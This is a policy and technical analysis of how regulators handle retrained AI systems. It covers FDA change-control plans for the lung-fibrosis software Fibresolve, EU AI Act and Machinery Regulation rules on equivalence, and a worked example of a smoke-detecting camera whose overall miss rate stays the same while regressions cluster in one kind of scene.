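Fibresolve, made by the company Imvaria, is software that analyses a CT scan of the lungs for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring disease that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related ones. It reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". Specialists consider this result alongside other evidence before deciding whether the patient needs a biopsy.

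The device had no predicate, so Imvaria used the De Novo route, and FDA authorised it in 2024. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF. The software flagged 41 percent of the patients with IPF (its sensitivity) and left 87 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity). A panel of five experts, who saw the scans and patient records but no biopsy results, had a sensitivity of 13 percent and a specificity of 96 percent. FDA authorised the device for scans with thin slices. On the 137 such scans in the test, the software's sensitivity was 55 percent and its specificity 82 percent.

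FDA disagreed with how Imvaria had defined success. For each measure, the company used the benchmark that was easier to beat. It compared the device's sensitivity with that of the cautious expert panel, which missed most cases, but compared its specificity with a fixed target of 80 percent, well below what the panel achieved. FDA nevertheless found "a small probable benefit", partly because IPF is hard to diagnose. Because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018, FDA also required Imvaria to study the device on modern scans after release.

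The first authorisation covered only the original model. On 7 November 2025, FDA (2025) cleared Fibresolve again, this time with a plan, and the predicate was the original Fibresolve. The public summary permits three kinds of change:

- a new model architecture;
- new training data;
- additional inputs, such as the patient's age, sex and lung function.

For all three, the new version must be substantially equivalent to the prior version under the statistical standards of the original clearance, and its performance must be at least "non-inferior". The summary doesn't give the margin for non-inferiority, so a doctor reading it could not tell how much worse a new version is allowed to be.

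FDA's letter requires Imvaria to submit a new notification if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to the intended use. The company must first judge whether a departure is significant, although FDA's guidance strongly encourages manufacturers to discuss such cases with the agency.

### The second version of Fibresolve

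*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), an article about the next version, gives the missing margin. In that version, Imvaria added a second model that uses age, sex and a breathing measurement as well as the scan. The software combines the two models' results, or uses only the original model if the extra information is missing. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author.

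The plan set the margin at 10 percentage points. For sensitivity, the new version passes if

lower confidence limit of (s₁ − s₀) > −10 points

and the same rule applies to specificity. The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original test.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
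| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, though the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The 10-point margin is wide for a device that finds only 41 percent of cases, because a fall that large would lose about a quarter of the patients it detects. But the company also tested version 2 against a fixed minimum sensitivity of 30 percent. A version would have to find about 33 of the 83 IPF patients to show, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that its sensitivity exceeds that minimum. Version 1 found 34, so the fixed minimum was stricter than the margin in this test.

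The article does not count regressions, but they can be calculated from its totals. The two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients, and version 2 was right about six more patients than version 1, so it corrected eight old errors and made two new ones. The same calculation for the 137 thin-slice scans gives five corrections and two new errors, so both regressions were on the kind of scan for which FDA authorised the device. Two regressions may be acceptable in exchange for eight corrections, but a plan that specifies only average performance would also allow a version with 20 regressions and 26 corrections.

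FDA asks manufacturers to consider high-risk groups and difficult cases, which would reveal some clusters of new errors. Its long list of example questions does not include a count of regressions. Imvaria compared subgroups, but many were too small for firm conclusions.

Reusing the 300 patients made the comparison fairer, since any difference had to come from the software. But developers who see the results for each version can gradually adapt their models to the test patients, even if they never train on them. FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. Imvaria kept the test patients separate from its training data. The danger is probably small after one update, but it would grow with every version.

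The age of the scans is a larger problem. FDA had already doubted that scans from 2005 to 2018 represented modern practice, and the published comparison used the same scans. It therefore estimated R(f₁, P₀), the new version's risk under the old conditions, but patients today face R(f₁, P₁), its risk under current conditions. The comparison showed that the update did no obvious harm on old scans, but it did not resolve FDA's doubt.

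### How many devices have plans

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in the public summaries of 28 of 168 devices that FDA cleared or approved in 2024, or 16.7 percent. Fifteen of the 28 devices were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. According to Healthcare Dive, FDA has authorised plans under all three main routes to market.

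The 2024 devices are a small part of the total. *AEGIS* reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. Many of these predate the 2022 law, so the share of all AI devices with a plan is probably well below 16.7 percent. A manufacturer can add a plan later, as Fibresolve's did, but this takes another submission.

Only 73 of the 168 summaries included the test patients' sex, and only 26 included their race or ethnicity. Without this information, a hospital cannot tell whether the test patients resembled its own, and outsiders cannot check whether retraining has made a device worse for a particular group.

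FDA recommends that public summaries describe, except for trade secrets, the planned changes, the test methods and the performance that new versions must reach. Fibresolve's summary describes the changes and test methods but is vague about the required performance. Trade secrecy is a weak reason for omitting those details, as it is for withholding RDW's test results.

### Drift after clearance

In hospitals, data shift can come from new scanners, different patients or changed procedures. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because a decline is not in itself a reportable event. Suppose a cancer detector falls from finding 90 percent of tumours to 80 percent. Doctors already expect it to miss some, and may not discover a particular miss for months.

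Recall figures have much the same weakness, since a recall begins only after somebody identifies a fault. A device with no recalls may have kept its accuracy, or nobody may have measured it.

In the original Fibresolve test, the software wrongly flagged 7 percent of patients without IPF on scans with slices of 1.5 to 3 millimetres, and 32 percent on scans with the thinnest slices. If hospitals switched to thinner slices, false positives could rise by that much with no change to the model. The groups were small and their confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference may be much smaller. Imvaria could list slice thickness as a condition of use and monitor it, which is easier than monitoring an unknown feature of the images.

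A plan can help with data shift by letting the manufacturer retrain without waiting for another review, but someone has to notice the shift first. Section 515C allows FDA to require notification when a device does not function as intended under its plan. In the guidance, FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance, but it asks whether they have a specific monitoring plan and, if not, why they think one is unnecessary. FDA's 2025 draft guidance goes further and, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift.

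### Criticism of the plans

One objection to 510(k) is that small differences can build up along a chain of predicates, as they can when a manufacturer compares each version only with the last. In section 515C, Congress partly blocked this for devices with plans by letting a competitor use the originally cleared version as a predicate, but not a version the manufacturer changed under the plan.

The block ends if the manufacturer later makes another submission and FDA clears the device with its accumulated changes. That version can then become a predicate. FDA says it will look at the device's current performance at that stage but does not intend to review again whether each earlier change was adequate. Protection against a slow decline therefore depends largely on whether the manufacturer kept comparing its versions with the original.

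Critics also object that the clinical evidence is limited. A test on stored scans measures how often the software agrees with a diagnosis, but it doesn't measure whether patients were treated sooner or lived longer. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues reply that a new clinical study for every revision would be slow and expensive, and that a comparison on known cases is far more efficient. That argument is good for small changes to a device whose benefit is well established, but weaker for Fibresolve, because FDA found only a small probable benefit in the version that later ones have to match.

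Another complaint is that plans are too narrow. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article about a European proposal to introduce similar plans, notes that they cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that such changes are often impossible to foresee with innovative devices. (The EU's AI Act already has an exception for changes fixed in advance, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.) But the narrowness also makes the approval meaningful, because FDA can judge a test for a known type of change. The manufacturer can still make an ordinary submission for any other change.

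Supporters worry more about delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without well-designed plans, repeated reviews could keep improvements from patients.

Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from a few fixed answers, will make the tests harder to define. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), written on behalf of an industry that includes device manufacturers, warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay access to useful products and discourage investment.

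Some developers now use one AI model to grade another's answers and choose which version to release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for these automated judges. If the judge scores confident answers above correct ones, the developer could select a worse version and then cite the same judge's scores as evidence that it had improved. The article proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way, even if the plan already permits that type of change.

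## Equivalence and change rules in the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

The EU's AI Act also lets a company cover some later changes to a product in its first assessment, much as American change plans do for medical devices. Several of the Act's clauses resemble the building code's test of equivalence. The requirements behind these clauses will not apply to high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

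### High-risk systems and their dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. An AI system counts as high-risk if it has one of the uses the Act lists, in areas such as recruitment, education and policing. It also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or itself a product, for which EU safety law requires a third-party assessment. The company that supplies the system, called the provider, must manage its risks, check its training data, document it, and make it accurate and robust. Depending on the system, either the provider or a notified body then carries out a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets these requirements. A notified body is an independent organisation designated by a member state.

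In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. It did not postpone the articles on standards, equivalence and conformity assessment, so providers already have rules for proving compliance with requirements that do not yet bind them.

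| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: obligations for general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: standards, common specifications and conformity assessment (Articles 40, 41 and 43) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: requirements for the listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: requirements for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 |
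| Machinery Regulation: further requirements for AI | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

### Harmonised standards and common specifications

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not give a figure. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. The brick table in the building code works the same way. A provider can choose not to follow the standard but must then show directly that the system meets the Act's requirements.

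According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission can write common specifications itself if no standard on the subject has been published and none is expected within a reasonable time. The standards organisations must also have refused the Commission's request, missed its deadline, or produced standards that do not comply with the request or insufficiently address fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and the Commission must repeal them when it publishes a standard that covers the same requirements.

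Under Article 41 of the AI Act, a provider that does not follow the common specifications must "duly justify" that its own technical solutions meet the requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". This is the closest wording in the Act to the alternative-materials clause, but the article does not list the properties to compare, set rules for tests, or specify who judges equivalence.

Who assesses a system depends on its type, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must go to a notified body if it has not applied the available standards or specifications. For the other listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. The national authority that polices products on sale can disagree only afterwards. The building clause instead requires an official to approve the alternative before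 anyone builds with it.

Nobody has yet had to rely on the "at least equivalent" option. The requirements do not apply yet, and in July the Omnibus still listed common specifications as delayed.

The Omnibus also added an equivalence clause, Article 2(13), for comparing laws rather than products, so a manufacturer cannot use it to get an individual product approved. If the safety law for medical devices, for example, protects people at least as well as a particular requirement of the AI Act, the Commission can limit that requirement for those devices, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details, and the European Parliament or the Council can block them.

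### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate obligations on documentation and copyright, and providers of the most capable models also have obligations on safety. Until a harmonised standard exists, they can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

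A company that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Articles 53 and 55 do not set a method for doing so. The test is also looser than equivalence, because the company's measures must be adequate for the legal obligations but need not match the code point by point.

At least two companies put themselves in this position in 2025. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, but the Omnibus does not require it to do the same for one company's alternative. Outsiders may therefore never learn what the Commission accepted, whereas anyone can read an ICC-ES evaluation report.

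### Which changes need a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the term covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

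Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exception seems not to cover frozen models, which do not continue to learn. But a provider should still be able to plan a frozen model's retraining, because the definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes to any system.

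In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses an AI system to estimate the risk that a patient will die or have serious complications after surgery. The vendor retrains the model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update probably doesn't need a new assessment, because the vendor had declared a plan for such updates beforehand.

The update can still affect other systems in the hospital. Another vendor's alarm system monitors patients after surgery and alerts staff if they get worse. To limit false alarms, it uses looser thresholds for patients with a low risk score. Suppose the update moves 40 of every 100 elderly patients from high risk to low (an invented figure). The new scores may be more accurate, but the alarm's developers validated its thresholds with the old ones. The alarm is now a frozen model whose input data has shifted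 because the risk score's vendor retrained its model. Since nobody has changed the alarm, its vendor has no modification to assess.

CERRE also describes a change that probably needs a new assessment. A retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then feeds in performance reviews and attendance records to rank existing employees for promotion, and adds a function that analyses videos of candidates. The first assessment covered none of this. The retailer becomes the provider of the modified system and has to arrange the new assessment. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must help by supplying documentation, information about known failures and access for testing.

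Many ordinary updates are harder to classify. If the retailer retrained the system on the past twelve months of applications, its accuracy for some demographic groups could shift slightly relative to others. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist could change the risks without any new code or data. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases in June 2026. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not count, with performance thresholds where feasible. Companies including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. Both the companies and the authorities would benefit from predictable rules.

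Providers have what CERRE calls a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment, since a broader one covers more later changes. In the US, the FDA reviews a change plan before authorising it, but in the EU a provider of recruitment software assesses its own system and so in effect approves its own plan. Later changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. If the provider drafted those limits vaguely, an authority would struggle to prove that a retrained model had exceeded them.

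The transitional rules give some providers a reason not to retrain. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Because retraining could end the exemption, a provider might leave a frozen model unchanged even after data shift has caused it to make more mistakes.

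### Learned safety components in machinery

The press camera from earlier sections would come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. A correction moved its starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software to machinery makers.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. A European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that a third party must always assess. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The fifth is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The sixth is machines with such systems built in, for which the third party assesses only the built-in system.

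One concern while the law was being prepared was whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before selling a product. Another was that software updates could change how a machine behaves after sale. An outside assessment addresses the first concern only if the assessor has better methods than the manufacturer, and the technical report TR 5469 acknowledges that nobody has adequate methods for some components.

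A second list covers products that manufacturers can still assess themselves in some cases, including conventional devices that detect people, such as light curtains. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, the manufacturer must fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, or else use a notified body.

Third-party assessment procedures include type-examination, in which the notified body examines a representative design. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, also lists assessment of the manufacturer's whole quality system and verification of single units. After a type-examination, the manufacturer must inform the notified body of changes that may affect conformity and obtain an addition to the certificate. A retrained press camera would normally need such an addition, because its error pattern is part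 of what the notified body examined. But the manufacturer first judges which changes matter, as Kingspan did when it dismissed the holes in its foil.

The Omnibus took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to products. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as accuracy, quality management and monitoring after sale. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 43(4), so how far a manufacturer can plan the retraining of a press camera depends on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification. CERRE describes that definition as similar to the general rule for products, under which a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and also requires new protective measures.

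The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the gap in requirements before August 2028. In their hypothetical example, a worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, and a forklift's AI collision-avoidance system fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Until the new requirements apply, the forklift's manufacturer has to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety rules but not the AI Act's rules on training data.

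Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such brakes from the high-risk category. The definition adopted in July should still include them. It excludes systems used solely for convenience or efficiency, but covers any system whose failure would endanger people.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) thinks the term includes frozen models. On this view, the risk comes from behaviour learned in training, and it matters little whether the training ended before the sale. A neural network that detects faults in a machine would therefore need a third-party assessment even if its parameters never changed after the sale.

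The ordinary meaning of the words favours manufacturers who want frozen models excluded. A press camera running a frozen model does not evolve by itself, since its developers make any new version. Intertek cites no specific provision for its broader reading, and it sells the kind of assessment that this reading would make compulsory.

There is a practical argument for the broader reading. Intertek notes that only a small share of AI products keep learning in use, and TR 5469 advises against such learning in any safety function. If the category excluded frozen models, it would cover almost nothing a careful manufacturer would sell. Lawmakers may have intended that, as a strict check on a rare and risky design, but the concern about assessing machine learning before sale also applies to frozen models.

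Under either reading, the press camera currently needs assessment by a notified body. If it is self-evolving, third-party assessment is always compulsory. If it isn't, it falls in the same category as conventional devices that detect people, and the manufacturer can assess it alone only by fully applying standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standards exist yet for a learned detector. The choice of reading will matter more once they do. It may also affect whether the AI requirements due in 2028 apply to the camera, because they cover only high-risk systems, and that classification depends partly on whether the law requires third-party assessment.

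The Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle the question in practice, though it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Machinery Expert Group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering seats, vibration, overhead power lines and the security of control systems. Ten weeks before the Regulation was due to apply, the editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions.

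### Equivalence without a benchmark

Standards under both laws are late. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request* (2024) for machinery dates from July 2024. In April 2026, the Machinery Expert Group was still waiting for the Commission's first decision to recognise harmonised standards under the new Regulation.

*Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, 2025) estimated that companies would have about six months to implement the AI Act's standards and would need at least twelve. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association and heads a company that tests AI. The Omnibus has since given providers of listed high-risk systems another 16 months, but this will help only if the standards appear well before the new deadline.

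Under a temporary rule, manufacturers can use harmonised standards or common specifications from the AI Act until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation. Authorities will presume that products that follow them meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. But the Commission has not yet added the new AI requirements, so the presumption currently has little to apply to. Ståhl and Romani add that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

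An equivalence clause is hard to apply without a benchmark. A building official can compare an unfamiliar wall with a brick wall that withstands fire for two hours, but a provider that wants to depart from common specifications has nothing to compare its system with until the Commission writes some. The Act itself requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the provider cannot tell from it whether a miss rate of 0.4 percent is acceptable.

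EU law partly addresses the lack of a benchmark by requiring an independent assessment. Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body if there are no standards or specifications, and makers of machinery products on the second list must use one if the standards are incomplete. But the notified body has no benchmark either, so it has to devise its own tests, and another notified body may devise easier ones. Article 43 of the AI Act generally lets providers of biometric systems choose any notified body, so a provider could pick the one with the easiest tests.

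ICC-ES avoids some of this by having a committee of code officials vote on acceptance criteria before it evaluates a new kind of product. Common specifications could serve the same purpose in the EU. The Commission would consult an advisory forum, member states would vote on the text, and every notified body would start from the same specifications. These would need figures, such as a maximum miss rate and a limit on regressions after retraining. Otherwise, comparing a system with them would be as hard as comparing it with the Act.

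For some learned components, the conventional device they replace can also serve as a benchmark. The press camera replaces a light curtain. The camera's 0.004 missed hands per hour, calculated earlier, is at least 40,000 times the failure rate of a curtain that meets SIL 3. The comparison is rough, because the curtain's rate describes faults in the device, while the camera can miss a hand when nothing is broken. But the gap is wide enough to show that the camera is not equivalent to the curtain.

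The forklift brake has no such predecessor, since the previous safeguard was the driver's attention. An assessor would have to compare a driver who has the brake with a driver who doesn't, because drivers may come to rely on it too much, as with Tesla's software. If the assessor ignored that effect, a brake that stops for half of the people in its path would look like an improvement over no automatic brake.

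## A smoke-detecting camera taken through the building clause

Unlike the forklift brake, a smoke-detecting camera has a conventional predecessor, the ceiling smoke detector. American fire-alarm rules already allow such cameras, and at least one manufacturer sells one that uses a neural network to determine whether to raise the alarm. Anyone who wanted to install the camera instead of the detectors the code prescribes would need to use the alternative-materials clause.

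### How the rules treat video smoke detection

The 2007 edition of NFPA 72, the National Fire Protection Association's fire-alarm code, addressed video detection of smoke and flame, according to the history printed in NFPA's *National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code* (2025). The definition in the 2010 edition, quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Fire Side Chat*, covers any automatic analysis of live video to detect smoke. It applies both to rules a programmer wrote and to a model that learned from examples.

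A conventional spot detector typically protects about 900 square feet (84 square metres) directly below it. The fire engineer Camiel (2022) explains in *What's the Deal with Video Image Detection?* that NFPA 72 requires a performance-based design for cameras. Camiel adds that changes in lighting, airflow or building use can make a video system unreliable, so someone has to monitor each installation closely.

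The cameras also need a listing from a testing body. One standard for this, FM Approvals' *Examination Standard for Video Image Fire Detectors for Automatic Fire Alarm Signaling* (2023), has its own small equivalence clause. FM Approvals can certify a detector with characteristics not anticipated when the standard was written if its performance is "equal, or superior" to what the standard requires. Those requirements include a series of tests. The camera must detect burning paper, wood and a flammable liquid, as well as smouldering smoke. It must also respond within 30 seconds to burning pans of heptane and alcohol, a metre-high methane flame and two burning cardboard boxes full of crumpled paper. It must not raise a false alarm when someone welds nearby or switches on a heater or a halogen lamp, or during 30 days in an ordinary office at its highest sensitivity.

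ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2017), an international specification, adds tests with uneven lighting and simulated dirt on the lens. ISO has since withdrawn it and linked it to a 2024 standard. The specification excludes detectors with special features for which it has no test, whereas FM Approvals would accept them on proof of equal performance.

Both documents rely on laboratory tests, which may reveal less about a camera than about a brick wall. The FIA, a British trade association, considers it very difficult to assess a video detector away from the place where it will work, because the detector looks for visual changes in that particular scene (*Fact File 98 Video Fire Detection Systems*).

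### What happens when the software changes

FM Approvals requires each version of the software to have a release level that the product can display, and any change to the main program must change that level. Only the manufacturer and its agents can alter the program, although authorised users can adjust settings for their site. The manufacturer must tell the certifier beforehand about changes to components, raw materials and several other things, but software is not named among them. The certifier must also authorise changes to documents listed as critical in its report, so whether a retrained model needs authorisation may depend on which documents are listed.

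NFPA 72 also requires tests in the building. The 2010 edition required them after any change to a video system's software or settings. An older edition, quoted in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, covers changes to site-specific software, such as the program that controls which bells ring. After such a change, technicians must test every function they know it affects, plus 10 percent of the detectors and other triggering devices it does not directly affect, up to a maximum of 50. Adding three detectors, for example, can affect lift recall and the labels on the control panel, according to the NFPA Journal (2021). Cunningham Security (2026), an alarm company, confirms that recent editions keep this testing rule.

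A change to the executive software, the main program that runs the system, requires a functional test of only 10 percent of the system, with at least one device on every circuit. A retrained model would probably count as executive software, since the manufacturer supplies it and users can't alter it. The rule makes sense for an ordinary program, where the usual worry is that an update has broken a connection, but retraining a model can change how the system detects smoke without breaking any connection.

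The rules slow the kind of overnight update that a carmaker can send to its whole fleet. The 2022 edition let authorised people change programming remotely, but the trade magazine SDM reports that a qualified person must be on site during certain activities.

### A camera with a neural network

Bosch's Aviotec 8000i IR is a camera that uses a pre-trained neural network to identify smoke or flames in images, as a Bosch product manager explains in GIT Sicherheit's *Video-Based Fire Detection*. In Bosch's own laboratory, the camera detected smoke up to three times faster than detectors that draw in air through pipes.

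Bosch is more cautious in its manuals. The commissioning manual, *AVIOTEC 8000i IR* (2023), describes the camera as a supplement to other fire detection and warns that video systems must "in no way" replace conventional fire alarms. FM Approvals likewise does not regard video detectors as a direct replacement for standard detection in open areas. In the planning manual, Bosch (2024) tells users to test fire detection after updating the camera's firmware and warns that the camera may miss a moving fire, such as one on a conveyor belt.

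The German certifier VdS approved an earlier Bosch camera in 2018, and it received an Australian certificate in April 2019, according to the trade site TheBigRedGuide. With firmware 7.61, Bosch gave that camera an AI component that weighs the results of more than 20 algorithms and decides whether to raise an alarm. Owners could later upgrade to version 7.72 for free. If a certificate named only the camera model, a building official could not tell from it which of these versions the laboratory had tested.

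### Naser's two uses of equivalence

M.Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, has worked on equivalence between learned models and building codes in two ways. *Integrating Machine Learning Models into Building Codes and Standards* starts from an equation in a code, such as one that predicts the strength of a structural member. Naser identifies the properties engineers expect of the equation, including how causes relate to effects, then adjusts a model until it preserves these properties and meets a set of similarity and performance measures. The model then qualifies as equivalent, and engineers could use it in place of the equation. The method worked for seven structural phenomena from codes in North America, Australia and elsewhere.

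An equation is a convenient benchmark because an engineer can calculate its answer for any input and repeat the comparison after retraining the model. The comparison should use inputs that were not used to adjust the model. But a model that must agree with the equation tends to reproduce the equation's errors. Smoke detection has no such equation, so an evaluator has to compare the camera with another detector in actual fires.

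Naser's other route is the clause itself. The legal review described earlier compares learned models with computer simulations of fire, which performance-based codes accept if they meet established accuracy benchmarks. Naser also reports proposals for shared sets of accepted data, suggests pilot projects before wider use, and acknowledges that a model may drift from its validated state.

### The building with an altered alarm threshold

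A later article, *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* (Naser, 2026), deals with a change made after a system is in use. Sensors in an imaginary office building feed a model that calculates a daily index of structural distress. A high value indicates that a column may punch through the floor slab it supports. Everyone must leave if the index exceeds 0.85. Staff must call the engineer if it exceeds 0.65 and there is also a special condition, such as heavy equipment or an event with more than 300 people.

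After six months, weekend furniture moves keep pushing the index to between 0.66 and 0.68, and the owner asks for fewer nuisance alerts. The engineer studies three months of data and raises the lower threshold to 0.70. In one version, the engineer revises the building's monitoring charter so that the new threshold covers only rises that last a single day, while the old one still applies to anything that persists beyond 24 hours and the rule about special conditions stays. In the other, the engineer emails the new number.

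Four months later, a technology conference brings in heavy displays and the index reaches 0.68. Staff who have the charter recognise a special condition and call the engineer, who has them spread the load and arranges an inspection. With only the email, they would do nothing, because the index is still below 0.70.

The number was the same in both buildings. Naser concludes that the fault was the missing documentation, and that the new threshold may have been technically justified. Naser also thinks that existing professional duties are enough and that machine learning needs no new regulations.

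The argument is convincing for a threshold, because everyone can predict that raising one from 0.65 to 0.70 removes the alerts between those values. After retraining, though, the same floor under the same load might produce an index of 0.60 instead of 0.68, and the numbers in even the most careful charter would then have a different meaning. Finding out what the new model did would require a test, because the documentation would show only that the engineer had installed it.

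### An invented camera and its benchmark

This example and its numbers are invented. A company makes a camera that uses a neural network to detect smoke. A town wants to install it in its library's reading room, which is 12 metres high and has white walls, instead of the spot detectors that the code would require there. Because FM Approvals and Bosch both advise against such a replacement, the company applies under section 104.2.3 of the International Building Code.

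The intended purpose is to detect smoke in the reading room early enough for people to leave. It doesn't include fires in the book store next door, which is outside the camera's view.

The benchmark is the spot detectors that the code would require on that ceiling. Smoke thins and cools as it rises, so spot detectors perform worse in high rooms. The camera is therefore easier to justify here than in an office, and the company couldn't use the result for offices. However, spot detectors work in the dark and are unaffected by a banner that blocks the camera's view. The clause lists effectiveness as a single property and doesn't specify whether faster detection in the open room can make up for blindness behind a banner. The evaluator would do better to require a clear view as a condition of use than to let the camera's speed offset its blindness.

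No existing standard quite fits the claim. FM Approvals' standard for ordinary detectors, *Smoke Actuated Detectors for Automatic Alarm Signaling* (2020), excludes video systems, and its video standard was not written for cameras that replace those detectors. An approved agency therefore writes criteria, and the building official approves the test procedure.

The agency sets 60 fires in a full-sized copy of the room, with the spot detectors on the ceiling and the camera on the wall, so that both are exposed to the same smoke. It also runs the camera's software on 10,000 recorded clips of smoke in different rooms, with different fuels and lighting. The fires meet the clause's requirement for tests large enough to predict performance once installed. The clips provide variety that would be too expensive to get from fires alone.

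The camera raises the alarm before the spot detectors in all 60 fires. The zero-failure calculation used earlier for operating hours gives the agency 95 percent confidence that the camera would fail to raise the alarm first in fewer than 5 percent of such fires. It also misses 100 of the 10,000 clips, a measured miss rate of 1 percent, and the agency can be 95 percent confident that the true rate for clips like these is below about 1.2 percent. These figures are generous compared with the research system described in NYU's *Intelligent Fire Detection Technology Enhances Building Safety*, which identified fires with 80.6 percent accuracy, though accuracy is not the same measure as the miss rate.

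The agency also tests for false alarms, dirt, vibration and loss of power, which affect durability and other aspects of safety. Its evaluation report lists the software version, the criteria and the conditions of use, including a minimum light level and a range of room heights. The official accepts the report for the library and files the decision, which would be reasonable on this evidence.

### The same total after retraining

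Some months later, the company retrains the model on clips from dim car parks, where the first version often failed. The agency runs the new version on the same 10,000 clips.

| Clips | Number | Missed by old version | Missed by new version | Old misses corrected | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale smoke against pale walls | 200 | 2 | 42 | 0 | 40 |
| All others | 9,800 | 98 | 58 | 40 | 0 |
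| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

Both versions miss 1 percent overall, so if the criteria limit only the overall miss rate, the new version passes as the old one did. But the new version misses 21 percent of pale smoke against pale walls, up from 1 percent, and the library has white walls and is full of paper that can smoulder.

The camera's miss rate in a building depends on how often each kind of scene occurs there. Pale smoke on pale walls makes up 2 percent of the test clips. If it made up half of the fires in the library, the old version would miss 1 percent of the library's fires and the new one about 10.8 percent. A car park with dark walls would be safer with the new version, so a single approval of the camera would not be accurate for both buildings.

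The retest under NFPA 72 would probably not find the problem if technicians used different kinds of smoke in different buildings. With a miss rate of 1 percent, the old and new versions of the camera would each pass 50 independent trials in a row about 60 percent of the time.

### Comparing the versions clip by clip

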